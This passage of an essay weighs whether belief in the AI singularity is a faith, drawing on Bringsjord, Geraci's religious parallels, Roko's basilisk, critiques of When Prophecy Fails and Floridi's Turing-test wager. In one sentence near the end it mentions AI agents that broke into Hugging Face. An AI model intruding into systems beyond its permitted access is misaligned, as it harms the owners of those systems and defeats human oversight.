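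The full chapter disputes the first premise of Chalmers's argument, that human-level AI will arrive eventually unless something prevents it. If human minds can compute things that no ordinary computer can, machines would never match them. Nothing in mathematics rules this out, so the premise is not certain. The futurist Michael Anissimov replied that decades of cognitive science provide evidence against this possibility, and that people have often been wrong to think humans special.

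Bringsjord and his co-authors are right that the premise is uncertain, but so is nearly every premise about the future. Astronomers believe that a large asteroid will hit the Earth sooner or later. They infer this from craters and from the orbits of known asteroids. They haven't perceived the impact and can't deduce it from premises beyond doubt, so if the only choices are proof, perception and faith, they hold this belief on faith. If the milder kind of rationalism allows their inference, it must also allow inferences about AI, which then have to be judged on their quality.

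Vinge made a similar reply in 2012. He thought pure rationalism was useless outside mathematics, and said planners have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He readily admitted that some entrepreneurs have an element of faith, and said that without it there would be fewer failures but also fewer inventions.

Vinge also answered a reasonable complaint from Bringsjord and his co-authors, who had searched the believers' writings for an account of how superhuman intelligence differs from human intelligence and found none. He gave the example of a machine that passes Turing's test and then runs much faster. He called this "weak superhumanity", because he expected real superintelligence to involve much more than speed.

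Toddlers no longer outperform the best language models in conversation. Bringsjord and his co-authors also proposed a milestone for machines, writing a program when given a simple function in standard mathematical notation. Today's systems write long programs from instructions in ordinary English. If the toddler's superiority was evidence against the singularity in 2011, the loss of that superiority should be some evidence in favour.

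It is less clear how much this should count, because both abilities concern the arrival of human-level AI and are little evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. Selmer Bringsjord had already conceded in 1992 that a machine would pass the Turing test one day, though he gave no date.

The 2012 verdict still stands by its own standard, because nobody has proved that a singularity will come or seen one. Bringsjord and his co-authors said that believers are fideists whatever the future holds. This is coherent, since someone who guesses the winning lottery numbers still had no good reason to expect them. But it means that only a better argument, and no event, can count against their charge.

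### Heaven, resurrection and software

Other scholars have compared the content of the belief with religious doctrine. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot found close parallels between the hope that people will live forever as software and the traditional promise of a blissful life after death. She discussed a possible explanation, "terror management" theory, which holds that people adopt some beliefs to cope with the fear of dying.

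In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) compares popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as the Book of Revelation. He calls the modern version "Apocalyptic AI".

| Ancient apocalypse | Apocalyptic AI |
|---|---|
| The world is full of evil, and good people suffer in it | Bodies learn slowly, forget quickly and die |
| God will soon defeat evil | Technological evolution will soon overcome the body's limits |
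| God will establish a new kingdom | Intelligent machines and uploaded minds will live in cyberspace |
| The saved will receive glorified, angelic bodies | People will copy their minds into machines and live forever |
| The dead will rise | Computers will simulate the dead closely enough to bring them back |

The comparison is reasonably fair to Kurzweil, who has called his work a "spiritual quest" and written that people need a new religion. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, also find a parallel in the order of events. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the final destruction and the New Jerusalem. In the modern version, technology first creates a paradise on Earth and then ends biological life.

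Geraci also looked at Japan, where people tell different stories about robots. When industrial robots first arrived in Japanese factories, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. This supports Geraci's view that local religion influences what people expect of machines. It suggests that part of the Western story comes from its audience, though we can't tell from it which part.

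Geraci's comparison fits some singularity believers much better than others. Moravec and Kurzweil promise a kind of heaven, but Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to kill everyone. Another difference is that in the ancient texts God has already settled the outcome, so a campaign to stop it would make little sense, whereas Floridi's third commitment assumes that people can change it.

Roko's basilisk is a closer parallel for the fearful believers. In this thought experiment, a future superintelligence punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help to build it. It clearly resembles both hell and Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* describes communities that deride religion and aim to perfect human rationality, yet return to religious themes. But few people who worry about superintelligence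 take the basilisk seriously.

None of these resemblances shows that the belief is false. A warning about nuclear war also has a sudden end, a guilty humanity and a call to change before it is too late, yet nuclear weapons are real. Proudfoot herself wrote that her psychological explanation doesn't falsify the singularity hypothesis, any more than it falsifies the claims of religion. Geraci thinks the promises matter because they influence public debate and funding, "whether or not they are plausible".

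The resemblance does weaken the evidence that enthusiasts' belief provides. If a story appeals to people because it promises an escape from death, many will believe it even if it is false. If, for example, 30% of enthusiasts would accept the story given good evidence and 20% would accept it given bad evidence, an enthusiast's belief is only 1.5 times as likely when the evidence is good as when it is bad. But a measurement of how long a task an AI system can complete doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the result comforting.

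Proudfoot argued more directly against uploading. If a backup of your mind is a mere copy, it is still a mere copy when the original is gone, so making it would not let you survive. This objection to the promise of survival doesn't depend on the promise resembling a religious one. It doesn't affect the forecast that superintelligent machines will exist, or the fear of them, since neither requires anyone to survive as software.

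### What happens after a failed prophecy

People who call the belief a faith often expect it to survive any number of missed dates. The usual evidence for this is *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their paid observers secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed she received messages from extraterrestrials. Martin predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand.

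No saucers or flood came. According to the book, Martin then received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had avoided publicity began to seek it, and most believed more firmly than before. Festinger explained such behaviour by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. On this account, people who have given up a job for a prophecy find it easier to convert others than to admit they were wrong.

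In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the book's central claims are false. The group had been recruiting long before December. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's main followers, sent out letters about the prophecy, and a magazine printed one in September. Messages that Martin attributed to extraterrestrials had told her as early as April to spread the news. After the prophecy failed, she recanted, and the group soon dissolved.

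One of Kelly's examples shows how the book could give the opposite impression. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots. On 18 December, after the saucers had failed to arrive when expected, she spent an hour and a half explaining it to an Air Force sergeant. The psychologists placed the first conversation in a period of little recruiting but took the second as a sign of new enthusiasm.

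Kelly also thinks Riecken helped produce the events he was studying. Martin called him "Brother Henry" and told him he was the favourite son of the highest God. On the night the saucers failed to come, Riecken made a sarcastic remark about one of her messages and walked out. Laughead followed him and gave a passionate speech about why he could not allow himself to doubt. Riecken went back in and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the light.

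Baggio and Amouroux (2026), in *When Criticism Fails*, dispute part of this, Kelly's statement that the psychologists knew their claims were false. They argue that the papers don't show intent, and that people with a strong theory can misread events in good faith. They quote several occasions on which Riecken denied receiving messages or declined to explain the prophecy. They suggest that his remark at four in the morning was a slip by a tired, bored observer.

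Their explanation is plausible, but it doesn't make the book reliable. They accept that Kelly may be right about the errors. An observer whom the group treats as a spiritual authority also influences it, whether he means to or not. Kelly lists later studies that also failed to find the predicted effect, including one of a Pentecostal group in 1962 and two of Jehovah's Witnesses, whose recruiting suffered after failed predictions. According to *When Rituals Fail*, many Millerites, members of an American movement that expected the world to end on a particular day, left when the day passed.

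Dawson (1999), in *When Prophecy Fails and Faith Persists*, reviewed the studies and concluded that many groups survive a failed prophecy. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, objects that surviving groups are easier to find. Suppose 100 groups make a failed prophecy and 20 survive. If scholars find 90% of the survivors but only 10% of the others, they will study 18 survivors and eight groups that collapsed, and will put the survival rate at 69% instead of 20%.

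Missed dates are therefore more likely to weaken a belief than the famous story suggests. But the comparison with singularity believers is loose, because they have never shared a single date, whereas Martin's whole group expected to leave on the same night. When Yudkowsky's dates passed, someone who expected the singularity in 2045 could sensibly go on believing. The movement's survival after one member's missed date is therefore little evidence that the belief is a faith. How forecasters responded to their own missed dates is better evidence.

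In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, Kelly adds that groups fare better after a failed prophecy if they based it on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than if they relied on a leader's private revelations. Published trends and surveys might protect belief in the singularity in a similar way, whether or not it is true, so its survival for sixty years is weak evidence for it.

### Floridi's wager

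Unlike most critics, Floridi set himself a test with his aubergine wager on the Loebner Prize. He took the deadline, 16 July 2018, from Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, who had said on 16 July 2013 that many people in AI thought a computer was close to passing the Turing test "within the next five years". No program won the gold medal in time, and Floridi reported in 2022 that the bet had been safe.

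His success counts against the people Schmidt had in mind. If they gave a win a 50% chance and Floridi gave it 1%, the result favours his view by about 2 to 1. It is much weaker evidence against singularity believers in general. Kurzweil expected a machine to pass in 2029, and someone with that view might have given a win by July 2018 a 10% chance, in which case the result favours Floridi's view by only 1.1 to 1.

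He compared the Turing test to a driving test, which can show that someone is an unsafe driver but cannot guarantee that they are a safe one. He called the Turing test "a really, very low bar" and wrote that no AI had ever cleared it. He concluded that programs kept failing in the same way, with tricks from the 1960s, and that this would remain the state of AI for any realistically foreseeable future.

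That part proved wrong within three years, when GPT-4.5 passed, at least in five-minute conversations. Floridi can fairly say that passing doesn't prove intelligence, since he said so in advance. But he treated repeated failure as evidence against true AI, so he has to treat success as some evidence for it. For example, if an intelligent machine would certainly pass and an unintelligent one had a 50% chance, a pass would favour intelligence by 2 to 1.

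### Agency without intelligence

Floridi thinks digital machines will do more and more tasks better than people without being intelligent at all, a view that doesn't depend on the Turing test. For him, a phone beats a chess master just as a dishwasher beats a person at washing dishes. He wrote in 2022 that agency, the ability to perform tasks successfully, has "irreversibly and successfully divorced intelligence". He held much the same view in 2015, when he described machines that outperform people "despite being no cleverer than a toaster".

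The prediction about tasks has done very well. By 2026 AI systems were writing most of the code at a leading AI company and had reportedly produced results in research mathematics. Floridi can describe all of this as agency without intelligence, but he could say the same of anything else they did, including curing cancer or running a government.

| What Floridi claimed | What would count against it | Result by 2026 |
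|---|---|---|
| No program will win the Loebner gold medal before 16 July 2018 | A winner | Correct |
| No AI will pass the Turing test in the foreseeable future | A program that passes | Wrong for short conversations; untested under stricter rules |
| Machines will do more and more tasks better than people | Progress stops | Correct so far |
| They will do so without any intelligence | He names nothing | Not testable as stated |
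| Superintelligence will never come, as far as we know | A superintelligence, or evidence from computer science that one is plausible | Holding, but he doesn't say what evidence would be enough |

He noticed this fault in other disbelievers. He wrote that they insist there is something computers cannot do, but that this something is "a conveniently movable target". He lists books by Dreyfus, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), and the word "Still" in the second title suggests that the target had moved.

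Changing the criteria for machine intelligence can be reasonable. Someone who thought chess required intelligence, and then saw a program win by searching through millions of positions, may have learned that it doesn't. It matters whether they admit the earlier error and say what they expect next, as it does for a forecaster who changes a date. Brooks did well here because he named in advance the abilities he would want from a true AGI, such as the manual dexterity of a six-year-old.

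The philosopher John Searle, whom Floridi counts among the AItheists, avoids the problem in another way. He argued that computers only manipulate symbols and so cannot understand anything, however well they perform. Because this isn't a forecast about performance, no performance can refute it, but it also gives no assurance that machines will remain safe. Searle thought Floridi believed in true AI, which Floridi denies.

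Floridi's view has the same limitation, though his conclusion is comforting. He argues that we can disregard any apocalyptic vision of AI because a game-playing program, like a dishwasher, has no intelligence. This follows only if nothing without intelligence can do enormous harm. The smallpox virus had no intelligence, yet it killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face may have understood nothing either.

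He does acknowledge that part of the dispute is verbal. If people define thinking as doing things better than humans by processing more data, he says, the disagreement is about language. Good's argument applies under either definition, because it requires a machine that outperforms people at designing machines, whether or not that machine understands anything.

Floridi could make his view testable by naming a task that agency without intelligence will not accomplish by a given date. For example, he might predict that before 2032 no AI system will run a research project to improve AI, from first question to finished result, without human help. If one did, he would have been wrong about something important. If he replied that an unintelligent machine could do that too, he would have granted the main thing that Good's intelligence explosion requires.
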